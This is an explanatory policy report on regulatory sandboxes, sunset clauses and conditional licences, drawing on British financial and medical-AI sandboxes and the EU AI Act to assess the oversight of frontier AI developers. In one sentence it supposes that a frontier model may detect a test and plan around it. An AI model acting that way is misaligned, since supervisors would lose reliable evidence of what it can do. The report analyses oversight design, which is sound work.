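# Regulatory sandboxes and conditional authorisations for overseeing frontier AI development

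## What sandboxes, expiring rules and conditional licences are, and what supervisors must know

Regulatory sandboxes, sunset clauses and conditional authorisations are legal tools for overseeing products that change faster than legislators can write rules for them. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with some rules relaxed. A sunset clause ends a law or rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A conditional authorisation lets a firm act only while it meets stated conditions, and the authority that granted it can narrow, suspend or withdraw it.

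Governments have used these tools for payment services, medicines and driverless cars. A newer question is whether they could work for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The developers that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, know far more about them than any official does. Economists call this gap information asymmetry, and every regulated industry has some of it. It makes lasting rules hard to write, because officials who don't understand a product can't specify well what the firm must do.

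### Acting before the rules are ready

When mobile money reached the Philippines in 2004, the central bank had no rules for it. The bank let two telecommunications companies run pilots under relaxed requirements, monitored them closely, and issued guidelines on electronic money five years later. People usually mean this sequence by "sandbox", but schemes with that name vary widely. Some waive rules for participants, while others, such as the one run by France's data protection authority, offer only legal advice. The French authority leaves "regulatory" out of its sandbox's name because participating firms must still obey the whole law.

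Sandboxes appeal to regulators because they can provide evidence that desk research cannot. CRI's *Regulators' Experimentation Toolkit*, a Canadian government handbook, recommends experiments where the situation is too new for precedents to help much, and where research and conversations with the industry have not answered the regulator's questions. But a sandbox test is short and involves few customers and only firms that chose to take part, so it will miss harms that appear only at scale. Some critics cited in The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* also worry that a sandbox makes products seem officially approved and does not address risks to the wider system.

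A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, so anyone who wants to keep the law has to argue for renewing it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, recommended such statutes as a response to newly recognised risks. In American states the term typically runs from four to twelve years, according to the Mercatus Center (2015), and legislative staff or state auditors usually review the law before it expires.

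Scholars disagree about whether sunset clauses help. Kysar (2011) denied that they tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD 2022) warned that they can even make lawmaking worse, because legislators may take a bill on trust when a review is coming and then treat the review as a formality, with few members present and little time for debate. It proposed an independent reviewer who reports to the legislature. The dispute rests more on argument than on data; Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) still reported a shortage of empirical studies.

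It also matters whether a restriction or a permission expires. A firm is free to proceed when a restriction lapses but has to stop when a permission lapses, so expiring permissions let the regulator keep control without taking any action.

Such permissions are a kind of permit, which Biber and Ruhl (2016) define in *The Permit Power Revisited* as an agency's discretionary grant of permission, under a statute and subject to judicial review, to do something the statute would otherwise prohibit. A general permit allows a whole class of activity until the agency objects, while a specific permit requires the applicant to wait until the agency has reviewed and approved the particular case. Biber and Ruhl recommend general permits where the risk is low and cases are similar, and specific permits where the risk is high and cases differ. Training runs, the computations that produce frontier models,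 would call for permits near the specific end of this range, because the possible harm is large and each new model can do things its predecessor could not.

A specific permit suits a regulator that lacks information because the applicant has to produce the facts. The regulator can also keep some control over the firm afterwards through post-approval conditions, such as duties to complete a trial or report incidents. Its control depends on how easily it can end the permission. American officials must hold a public hearing to revoke a general permit for filling wetlands, but they can let a five-year water-pollution permit expire without any procedure.

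Permits also have drawbacks. The paperwork burdens small firms most, and companies that already have permits find renewal easy, so licensing tends to favour incumbents. In the 1990s, the law professor Richard Epstein attacked the permit power as an enormous power in the state. Ruhl and Biber (2014) agree with that description in the longer original version of *The Permit Power Revisited*.

### What a supervisor does

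A supervisor is a public body that watches particular firms continuously and can act on what it learns. An agency that only issued permits would learn what applicants told it when they applied, but little afterwards. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes supervision as combining the power to gather non-public information with the discretion to act on it.

*Regulatory Monitors* (Van Loo, 2019) studies the staff who do this work at all nineteen large American federal regulators. These staff can regularly obtain non-public information from businesses without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing, by visiting the premises or requiring the firm to send in records. That makes them different from the colleagues who write rules and the lawyers who take offenders to court. They also do not run the firm. The San Francisco Fed, a regional bank of the American central bank,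 explains that bank examiners work to understand a bank and require it to correct what it manages badly.

Van Loo's best example comes from medicine. In 1961 Frances Kelsey, about a month into her job as an examiner at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), received what her supervisors described as routine papers for a new sleeping drug, thalidomide. She had no proof that the drug was dangerous, but she thought the evidence of its safety was too weak. She kept asking for better evidence than the FDA usually demanded and held back approval, while the manufacturer contacted the agency more than forty-six times to hurry it along. In Germany alone, thalidomide caused an estimated 10,000 cases of death or of missing or shrunken limbs in babies whose mothers had taken it. Kelsey's discretion made up for the lack of a rule until 1962, when Congress passed the kind of reporting requirements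 she had sought.

A fixed rule would not have helped her, because no one yet knew to write one. Fixed rules still have the advantages that firms can read them in advance and that they apply to everyone alike. One-off approval, such as a building inspection before anyone moves in, also comes before the harm, but oversight ends once approval is given, so it works for products that do not change afterwards.

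Liability is the remaining alternative. The state waits until someone has suffered harm and then makes the firm pay, so officials need not understand the product beforehand. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations in choosing between liability and safety regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the full harm, whether it would face a suit at all, and what each system costs to administer. Frontier AI developers know their models best, which favours leaving the precautions to them and suing afterwards, but the size of the possible harm favours regulation. Suppose a company could cause $100 billion of damage, owns $20 billion, and would escape a successful suit half the time. If the accident happens, it expects to pay $10 billion, so it has reason to spend on safety as if the harm were a tenth of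 its actual size. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) concludes that using both is generally better, because regulators know too little about risks and the threat of a suit is too weak.

The main drawback of supervision is weak accountability. The banking lawyer Tahyar (2019), in testimony to the United States Senate, complained that bank supervision happens in private and depends on staff discretion, while the rules for banks are written and public. Wills concedes that discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore supports supervision only where no other approach can achieve the aim and the aim outweighs the risk of giving officials so much discretion.

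### Having a document and being able to judge it

A supervisor may lack the information it needs, or may have it and be unable to judge it. American AI legislation offers an example of each. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is an example of the first. It requires large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models inside the company. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that the state does not receive the underlying data from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Officials therefore have no independent way to check the developer's account.

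The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Even with this nearly complete access, officials could not assess a model just by reading its weights. The department would need computers large enough to run the model, people able to design tests for it, time to carry them out, and something to compare the results with. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that policymakers cannot assess the risks for themselves without comparable information across developers.

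Legislators can grant supervisors access with a sentence in a statute, but building expertise takes years of hiring in competition with companies that pay much more. Some questions also have no known answer. If a developer cannot explain why its model behaves as it does, a supervisor who knows everything the developer knows will not be able to explain it either.

Officials who lack expertise tend to rely on the firm's, which can lead to regulatory capture, where a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. Capture can also happen when officials hope for a better-paid job in the industry. It doesn't require bad faith, since people who work among a company's engineers every day may come to see risks as the engineers do. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) raises the possibility of stationing some regulators permanently in developers' offices. They would see more there, but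 they would also be surrounded by the people whose views they are supposed to test.

### The stages from training to release

A government could require permission at several points in the life of a frontier model.

| Stage | What the developer does | What a permission could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chooses the data, the design and the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP) | Starting a training run above a set amount of compute |
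| Training | Runs the computation, often for weeks or months, and tests unfinished versions | Continuing past agreed points in the run |
| Internal deployment | Lets its own staff and systems use the model | Using the model for particular work, such as AI research |
| Limited release | Gives access to chosen customers | Which customers get access, and with what safeguards |
| Public release | Sells access to anyone, or publishes the weights | Putting the model on the market |

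Compute is the natural trigger at the planning stage because a developer must decide how much to use before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. At a limited release, there is a finished model to examine and the developer can still reverse its decision. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how cloud platforms already restrict models to identified customers under documented terms, granting access to an organisation, a project or a single access key, with procedures for revoking it. But once a developer publishes the weights and other people have copies on their own machines, withdrawing a licence will not bring those copies back.

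Most existing rules apply at release. Kwon and Casper trace this to product law, which assumes that a company first develops a product and then sells it, and that the danger begins with the sale. But frontier developers often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request, and they may let a model read and change private code and launch further training runs. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI had written about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. Outsiders see almost none of this activity, because internal models have no customers to complain about them and no rivals or academics to test them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the world's most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that build them, and finds that this stage is apparently ungoverned.

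The law on internal deployment is unsettled. The federal bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying models that break the rules could not apply to a model used only inside the company. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment. Kwon and Casper lean towards thinking that it does, because the Act counts supplying a system for one's "own use" as putting it into service.

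Even with a clear definition, it would be hard to time an inspection, because a model may never have a distinct launch day. Kwon and Casper imagine a developer that assesses a model in January and then adjusts it every day through February, with more training, new tools and new tasks. By March the model may be a substantially different system, although the developer could fairly call each change minor. Under the state laws, the developer decides which changes are large enough to report.

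To show that a law covers a company, regulators need to know how much compute it uses and what its models can do, but they often cannot demand those facts until they have shown that the law covers it. New York's law eases this problem by requiring large developers to register every two years, which identifies the companies but not the models they are running.

Supervisors in some other industries get involved earlier. American nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies must file trial protocols with the FDA before testing begins. AI oversight could also start earlier if the rules applied to companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models or their uses. Supervisors would then have less need to decide when a model counts as deployed.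 An early set of proposals, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), used revocable banking licences as a precedent for AI and noted that every kind of enforcement depends on adequate information.

Comparisons with banks and drugs have limits. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that regulators built the older mechanisms for slower technologies, within one country, and against risks that they could describe in advance and mostly undo. Unlike a drug, a frontier model may also be able to detect a test and plan around it. The older cases are still the best available evidence of how officials behave when the firm knows more than they do, provided one asks the same questions of each: whether the firm, the supervisor or nobody held the knowledge; what the supervisor saw and whether its staff could make sense of it; what it could withhold or withdraw, and how quickly; and whether it acted. The last question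 is needed because supervisors have sometimes had the documents, the skill and the legal power to intervene, and still let the firm carry on.

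## Britain's sandboxes for financial products and medical AI

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, opened the first scheme called a "regulatory sandbox" in June 2016. It hoped to increase competition by helping firms whose products did not fit the existing rules. By the FCA's count, more than 95 other regulators have copied the idea, and the European Union and the US state of Utah have since set up sandboxes for AI. Britain's medicines regulator has run one for medical AI since 2024.

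### How a financial test works

A firm applies with a product and a plan for testing it. The product must be intended for the British financial market, be genuinely new, and benefit consumers without exposing them to undue risk. The firm must also need the sandbox and be ready to use it, which normally means it has built a working version, signed up any partners and raised enough money for the test. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, a firm that already has a dedicated supervisor or a large compliance staff will struggle to show that it needs the sandbox. Most entrants have been start-ups.

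FCA staff refine the test plan with the firm and admit the firm to the sandbox once both sides agree on the plan. If the test involves a regulated activity, such as handling payments, the firm needs authorisation before the test starts. It receives a restricted authorisation, which covers only the activities in the test plan and, according to the FCA, typically limits the number or type of customers. The test lasts up to about six months, and the sandbox team monitors it closely. The firm then submits a report on the results. To expand, it has to ask the FCA to lift the restrictions, which stay in force until the FCA agrees.

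The FCA can relax fairly little regulation for firms in its sandbox. It can waive or modify its own rules for a test when they are too burdensome, and give a firm individual guidance on how it would interpret them. If it can do neither, it can promise in a letter not to take enforcement action. The promise lasts only as long as the test and covers only the FCA's own disciplinary powers. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* guidance, the promise does not limit the firm's liabilities to consumers, and the FCA cannot waive national or international law at all. Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?* reported on a survey of participants in which a majority found the authorisation process daunting.

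Every participant must also prepare an exit plan, so that it can close the test at any point with little harm to customers. The FCA adds other protections to suit the product, and its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes several. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee full refunds if the money went missing. One firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95 per cent of its value without interest, and the FCA made the firm hold extra capital in case the houses didn't sell. A firm testing automated financial advice sent customers their reports immediately, but told them not to act until a second message confirmed that a qualified adviser had checked the advice.

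The FCA does not allow sandbox tests of deposit taking, insurance underwriting or certain trading venues, because the services and the rules for them are too complex. In the sandbox's first year, start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance often could not meet the minimum requirements even for a small trial. They could instead act as intermediaries and leave the underwriting to an established insurer.

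### Evidence on funding and consumer safety

In the first two rounds, the FCA accepted 50 of 146 applicants, and 41 of these had tested or were testing by October 2017. It reported that most firms with a restricted authorisation had gone on to obtain a full one, but gave no exact number. Entry has since become harder. The FCA had accepted 172 of 629 applications by the end of 2023, or 27 per cent, according to figures it released in response to a freedom of information request. In the year to March 2026 it accepted 14 of 142, although some decisions may still have been pending. Only 44 per cent of the wholesale firms admitted in the scheme's earlier years went on to test their product.

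The best-known study of the results is *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), written mainly by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. It followed 56 start-ups from 2014 to mid-2019. The FCA had admitted the firms in five batches, so the study could compare those already in the sandbox with those that would enter later. After entry, firms raised about 15 per cent more capital over the next two years, or about $700,000 on an average deal. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, which is about half the average chance of 6.1 per cent. A second comparison matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that had never entered and found almost the same results.

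The change in probability is the more reliable of these two figures. Firms raised no money in about 94 per cent of quarters, and with so many zeros, the percentage from the main statistical method depends partly on the currency unit. However, the economists obtained similar results with other methods. They also found that 75 per cent of sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with 60 per cent of the matched firms.

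Young and small firms gained the most, and the extra money came disproportionately from foreign and first-time investors, who would know the least about these firms. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that the FCA's oversight reassured these investors. If so, the sandbox narrowed the information gap between firms and their investors, which is different from the gap between firms and their supervisor.

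*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) is less favourable. It found that sandbox firms did better than comparable outsiders, but not significantly better after taking part than before. This suggests that the scheme attracted or selected stronger firms and did little to improve them. The samples were small (46 participants in the analysis of company accounts and 38 in the analysis of fundraising), so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. It did find a benefit to the wider industry. After one start-up entered the sandbox, more new firms appeared in the same line of business and other start-ups there raised more money.

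Selection is a problem for both studies. Firms choose when to apply, and some may delay raising money until the FCA has accepted them, which would make the sandbox look more effective than it is. The FCA does not publish the names of the firms it rejects, so outside researchers cannot compare firms it narrowly accepted with firms it narrowly rejected.

Even a perfect estimate of the effect on funding would not show that customers were safe. Investors want to know whether a product will sell and whether the regulator will allow it, but a product that meets both conditions can still be bad for customers. Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to measure the effects on consumers. The FCA still lists the funding results among the achievements of its innovation services. More useful evidence would compare losses and complaints over several years between customers of former sandbox firms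 and customers of similar firms, but neither study makes this comparison.

The FCA's staff learned things from the tests that they could hardly have learned from paperwork. In one trial, a firm sent pounds to South Africa through a digital currency. Every transfer took less than an hour, and the best rates were 5 to 50 per cent cheaper than the best alternative. But trials of this kind also ran into volatile currencies, transaction fees and a shortage of exchanges. Staff also saw banks refuse accounts to participants, which prevented some firms from testing as planned. Research had already documented such refusals, but in the sandbox staff noticed that individual banks seemed to apply their own criteria inconsistently.

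### Testing AI on bank customers

In 2025 the FCA added two schemes for AI. Its Supercharged Sandbox gives firms shared data and AI tools for early experiments. According to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*, the sandbox accepted 17 per cent of 132 applications that year. AI Live Testing is for firms ready to use AI in the market. The FCA works on it with Advai, a British company that specialises in testing AI systems. The FCA plans to rely on existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI.

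The first group joined in late 2025, and Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (2026) lists NatWest, Monzo and Santander as members. A second group, including Barclays, Lloyds and UBS, started in April 2026. Retail Banker International (2026) reported that these trials involve real customers and cover investment guidance, money-laundering checks and "agentic" payments, which an AI system makes for the customer. The FCA (2026) expects testing to finish by the end of 2026 and will publish an evaluation in early 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether the scheme works.

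These participants are very different from the firms the original sandbox attracted. In 2025, 87 per cent of applicants to that sandbox and to the FCA's related advice service had fewer than ten employees. A large bank can limit a trial as tightly as a start-up can, but it could then offer the product to millions of existing customers, so a mistake the trial missed would spread much faster.

### The AI Airlock for medical devices

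The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) began its AI Airlock in April 2024, mainly to find out where the law on medical devices does not fit AI. That law depends heavily on a device's "intended purpose", the use its manufacturer declares. The intended purpose determines whether a product counts as a medical device, how strictly it is regulated and what evidence the manufacturer needs. This approach works best for products that behave the same way every time.

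After a pilot with four case studies, the MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications for a second phase, which ran from April 2025 until spring 2026. Three of the teams tested their products on data, while the other four only took part in workshops with regulators, clinicians and other experts.

One test involved TORTUS, software that turns conversations in a clinic into medical notes. If it suggests diagnoses, it may belong in a stricter legal category. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), about 39 per cent of real-world notes showed signs of going beyond the declared purpose without guardrails, compared with 20 per cent with them. Laboratory results alone would have led a regulator to overrate one guardrail, which was meant to stop people from manipulating the system through their instructions. It worked well in a virtual environment but had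 no significant effect in real-world conditions, because ordinary users weren't trying to manipulate anything.

Clinicians are supposed to catch the remaining errors, but workshop participants expected them to check less carefully as they came to trust the software. The MHRA therefore recommends that manufacturers monitor whether human review remains meaningful, for example by recording how long people spend on it. Such a decline is plausible, but nobody measured one during the phase.

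Updates also caused trouble. Some manufacturers, whose products are built on another company's general-purpose model, said that the model's behaviour can shift without a distinct event to report as a change. Changes outside the model can matter just as much. The makers of DeepX AI, which helps sort skin lesions by urgency, explored whether clinicians could gradually stop confirming its outputs, which would alter the risk to patients even if the software stayed the same.

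Another product, Octopath, raised the question of what to compare AI with. It examines tissue slides for cancer, and its developers said it detected 32 per cent more dividing cells than pathologists did. Molecular staining suggested that many of the extra detections were real. If so, scoring the software by its agreement with pathologists would count those correct detections as errors.

The MHRA learned all this from evidence that the participants produced. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* explains that they carried out all the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results themselves, while the agency helped to frame the questions and advised on methods. The TORTUS figures are unflattering to the company, which is some reason to believe them, but they do not show that the MHRA could have found the problem alone. Woodnewton, a research agency that evaluated the phase,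 reported that participants were very satisfied but wanted more technical AI expertise in the programme. Their most consistent request was for clearer guidance. The programme report has no formal status as guidance, and the MHRA's priorities for a third phase, which has three years of funding, include turning the report's lessons into policy.

### Why the tests were safe to run

The FCA could let unproven firms serve real customers because little could go wrong at once. Few people took part, and money is easy to refund if the firm has enough of it, so the FCA asked for refund guarantees and extra capital. A start-up cannot legally offer a regulated service without authorisation, and because these firms were small, the FCA could refuse them or set conditions without disrupting anyone's existing bank account or pension. The FCA has used this power freely at the point of entry. There is less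 evidence of how it acts during tests, since the one exit plan it reported in the first year was used because a firm had attracted too few customers, not because a product was dangerous.

A refund cannot undo a patient's injury, so the MHRA kept its tests away from treatment. In the Airlock, "real-world" testing means using past or synthetic data in a realistic setting, without influencing decisions about care. This protected patients, but it meant the tests could count errors in notes but not show whether those errors would have harmed anyone.

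This separation may be harder to maintain in the newest phase. On 23 November 2026, the MHRA and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses treatments for the health service, opened applications for a sandbox on AI in mental health. It will explore what evidence these products need and how regulators should evaluate them. Much of a chatbot's effect depends on how a distressed person responds to it, which cannot be learned from old records. A bad answer in a crisis may also do permanent damage. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research suggesting that 37 per cent of adults have used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Some of those chatbots may not legally be medical devices, which would put them outside the MHRA's control.

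## The European Union's AI sandboxes

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox. The EU wrote new rules for AI and added sandboxes to help firms comply with them, whereas the FCA opened its sandbox for products that did not fit existing rules. Articles 57 to 63 cover the sandboxes, tests outside them, and some concessions for small firms.

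The sandboxes mainly serve companies that develop "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or rates people's credit. No public authority licenses these systems, but before selling one, the company (the "provider") must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets requirements such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. Sometimes an independent assessor called a notified body carries out the assessment, but a provider that follows official technical standards can often do it alone.

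### How a firm takes part

Any company that develops an AI system, or plans to, can apply to join a sandbox. National authorities must offer broad access, keep up with demand, and give priority to small European firms. The European Commission's draft of the detailed rules would let small firms in free and allow authorities to recover their costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*.

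The firm and the authority first agree on a sandbox plan. It covers developing, training, testing and validating the system for a limited time before it goes on the market, and can include tests in real-world conditions. The authority must then explain what the Act requires, help the firm identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and examine whether the firm's precautions work. The current text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, also requires data protection authorities to take part if the system processes personal data.

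When a firm leaves the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did, the results and what both sides learned. The firm can use the report in its conformity assessment. Assessors must take it "positively into account" and speed up their work "to a reasonable extent".

If a significant risk emerges during a test, the firm has to reduce it. If no effective remedy exists, the authority can suspend the test or the firm's participation, temporarily or permanently. It must then inform the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act at EU level. But the Commission may read an exit report only if the firm agrees, and the report can be published only if both the firm and the authority agree. So a firm whose test went badly could keep the details from almost everyone except the authority that ran the sandbox, though the authority's annual reports, which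 have to cover incidents, might reveal some of them.

### Protection from fines and the limits of flexibility

If a firm keeps to the sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, no authority may fine it for breaking the AI Act. The same protection applies to another law, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for that law actively supervised the system and advised the firm on compliance. The firm remains liable for any damage to other people. For example, if a firm tests a hiring tool on real applicants and the tool unlawfully rejects some of them, those applicants can still sue even if the firm avoids a fine.

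This protection from fines resembles the FCA's promise not to take enforcement action, but European authorities cannot waive the AI Act as the FCA can waive some of its own rules. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, argues that the relevant parts of the Act probably apply inside a sandbox, since legislators would hardly have ruled out fines if there were no rules to break. She admits that the wording is unclear. A system in a sandbox is not yet on the market, so a firm could argue that market-related duties do not yet apply. The Act settles this for tests in real-world conditions, which do not count as putting a system on the market. It seems odd that the law is therefore clearer for tests that involve real people than for simulations.

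Where a law gives authorities discretion, they must use it to support innovation, which could mean applying a rule less strictly to a small company. Article 59 also allows firms in a sandbox to process personal data for certain systems that serve the public interest. Ahern thinks the conditions may be too burdensome to attract many applicants.

Under Article 60, providers of high-risk AI systems can test them on real people outside a sandbox, either themselves or with a customer, if they follow a testing plan. Article 61 requires informed consent from the people involved. This option originally covered only listed uses such as recruitment and credit. In 2026 legislators extended it to AI in many products that have their own EU safety laws. They also added Article 60a, which lets each member state decide whether to allow similar tests for products such as cars and aircraft. Large firms may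 prefer to test this way because it lets them avoid close contact with a regulator.

### Whether firms will want to enter

Ahern doubts that the sandboxes offer firms enough. The most valuable reward would be a presumption of conformity, under which authorities assume a system complies unless evidence shows otherwise. A sandbox does not provide this presumption, but firms can obtain it by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A company could spend months in a sandbox and then face the same assessment as a competitor that never applied, although it would have a helpful report to show the assessor.

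Concerns about confidentiality may also put firms off, since they may have to reveal algorithms and trade secrets to officials who also deal with their competitors. Spain's sandbox rules require "permanent confidentiality" for this information. That doesn't address a firm's fear that officials will find serious faults in its product, since the authorities keep their normal enforcement powers. This fear gives the firms with the weakest products the strongest reason to avoid a sandbox, even though they would learn the most from it.

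Sandboxes are also difficult for the authorities to run. A single sandbox might receive a credit-scoring tool, a face recognition system and software for emergency calls, so it needs staff who understand the technology, product safety and fundamental rights. Under the Act, sandboxes are also meant to promote innovation and competitiveness. Ahern, citing Genicot, warns that too much emphasis on these goals could confuse regulators about their role. She also predicts that authorities in different countries will interpret the Act differently and that firms will choose the most lenient sandbox. Governments that hope to attract AI companies will be tempted to offer leniency, which is a step towards regulatory capture.

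There is still a reasonable case for the design. Relaxing rules makes most sense when they are missing or out of date, and EU countries have used energy sandboxes to work out what new rules should contain. The AI Act, by contrast, is recent, and many firms' main problem is understanding it. A small company that cannot afford specialist lawyers gets free advice from the regulator and doesn't risk a fine for following it. Officials learn too, and the legislators' stated aims, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 139*, include improving the authorities' understanding of emerging risks so that they can adapt the law later.

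Withholding the presumption of conformity is also defensible. A presumption would strengthen the impression of official approval that already worries critics of sandboxes, and it would allow an authority to vouch for a product it had helped to shape. However, Novelli and colleagues, whom Ahern cites, argue that a presumption would spare firms from proving the same things twice. Luxembourg plans a compromise in which the sandbox gives an assurance of compliance and notified bodies still make the formal decision. Without a presumption, few firms are likely to apply, but its absence gives little reason to think the sandboxes are unsafe.

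### Spain's early start and the new deadline

Spain had a working sandbox well before it was required to have one. It took applications from late December 2024 until 30 January 2025, chose 12 of 44 projects, and opened for testing on 3 April 2025. The projects include a credit-rating tool, a facial recognition system, software that checks job applications against a vacancy, and a system that transcribes emergency communications. The national data protection agency and the medicines regulator take part, and the government intends to publish technical guides based on what the participants learn.

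Spain's sandbox received 44 applications, which suggests that some firms find the offer attractive even without a presumption of conformity, although it was a pilot and the first scheme of its kind in the EU. Spain accepted 27 per cent of applicants, the same rate as the FCA up to 2023. If other countries are as selective, they seem unlikely to meet the Act's requirement to keep up with demand.

Ahern's survey found that many of the other member states were still planning their sandboxes in June 2025. The Czech Republic, for example, had given the task to its standards agency. EPRS's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, mentions that Norway and the United Kingdom, which are outside the EU, already had AI sandboxes. Article 57 requires the AI Office to publish and update a list of planned and existing sandboxes.

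Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to set up national sandboxes. On 27 July 2026, a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus came into force and extended the deadline by a year. The law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems that the sandboxes are supposed to help firms meet. A country can still fulfil its duty by setting up a sandbox jointly with others or by joining an existing one that gives it equivalent coverage. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) criticises the Act's openness to experiment and learning for making its rules less stable. The Omnibus lends this some support, since legislators rewrote the sandbox articles before the first deadline.

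The common rules for running the sandboxes have also been slow to arrive. Article 58 requires the Commission to set them in an implementing act, a type of secondary legislation, partly to keep national sandboxes consistent with one another. The act must cover who is eligible, how firms apply and take part, and the terms of participation. The Commission published a draft, and its *Regulatory Sandboxes* notice invited comments until 13 January 2026. The EU's data protection supervisor sent formal comments on the draft in March (EDPS, 2026), when Spain's sandbox had already been open for eleven months. The Omnibus then also required the act to set out how sandboxes are governed and how data protection authorities supervise them.

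### The Council recommendation of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced that they had agreed common principles for regulatory sandboxes in all fields, not just AI. The Commission had proposed the recommendation containing these principles on 9 September. It did so without an impact assessment, according to the Dutch government's summary in 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026).

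Under the recommendation, governments should set clear conditions on eligibility, liability, intellectual property and confidentiality, and have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. The recommendation also encourages cross-border sandboxes and calls for joint guidance on evaluating them, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Better evaluation would be useful, because the British studies could establish little about consumer safety.

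Although the recommendation is not binding, Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Under the recommendation, unlike the AI Act, a sandbox may offer temporary exemptions from particular legal requirements. But a recommendation cannot override the Act, so national authorities still cannot exempt firms from it.

### Which systems the EU-level sandbox covers

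The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to open its own sandbox. The law firm CMS reported that under the original proposal the office would run one from 2028. The final text gives no start date and provides only that the office "may" establish one.

This sandbox is for AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75(1) of the Act. They include systems built on a general-purpose model where the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system, and systems that are, or form part of, one of the largest online platforms or search engines. Among the systems built on a company's own model, national or specialist authorities remain in charge of AI in products with their own EU safety laws, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, as well as certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

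| What a company wants to test | Which sandbox could take it |
|---|---|
| A chatbot built on the company's own general-purpose model | The EU-level sandbox, if the AI Office opens one |
| An AI feature in one of the largest online platforms | The EU-level sandbox, if the AI Office opens one |
| A start-up's hiring tool, built on another company's model | A national sandbox |
| A safety system for the power grid, built on the company's own model | A national sandbox |
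| A general-purpose model that is not yet part of any system | Neither, on the most natural reading |

The EU-level sandbox would therefore cover many of the products that frontier developers sell, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. National sandboxes mostly would not, because they are for systems that national authorities supervise. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which sets out the legislators' reasons, explains that they defined the scope this way to avoid overlap. Larger companies can apply to the EU-level sandbox, but small firms get priority there too, as do "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized firm.

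### Whether a frontier training run could enter

Article 57 names training among the activities a sandbox supports, but it refers to the training of "innovative AI systems", so it may not cover a frontier developer's training run. The Act distinguishes between systems and models, and a model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Article 2 lists providers of AI systems and providers of general-purpose models separately, according to the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). It covers both wherever they are located, so being American would not exclude a developer.

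The Omnibus keeps the same distinction. Article 88 gives the Commission its authority over general-purpose models, while Article 75(1) deals with systems built on them. The provision for an EU-level sandbox refers only to Article 75(1), so the most natural reading is that the sandbox does not cover a frontier training run as such.

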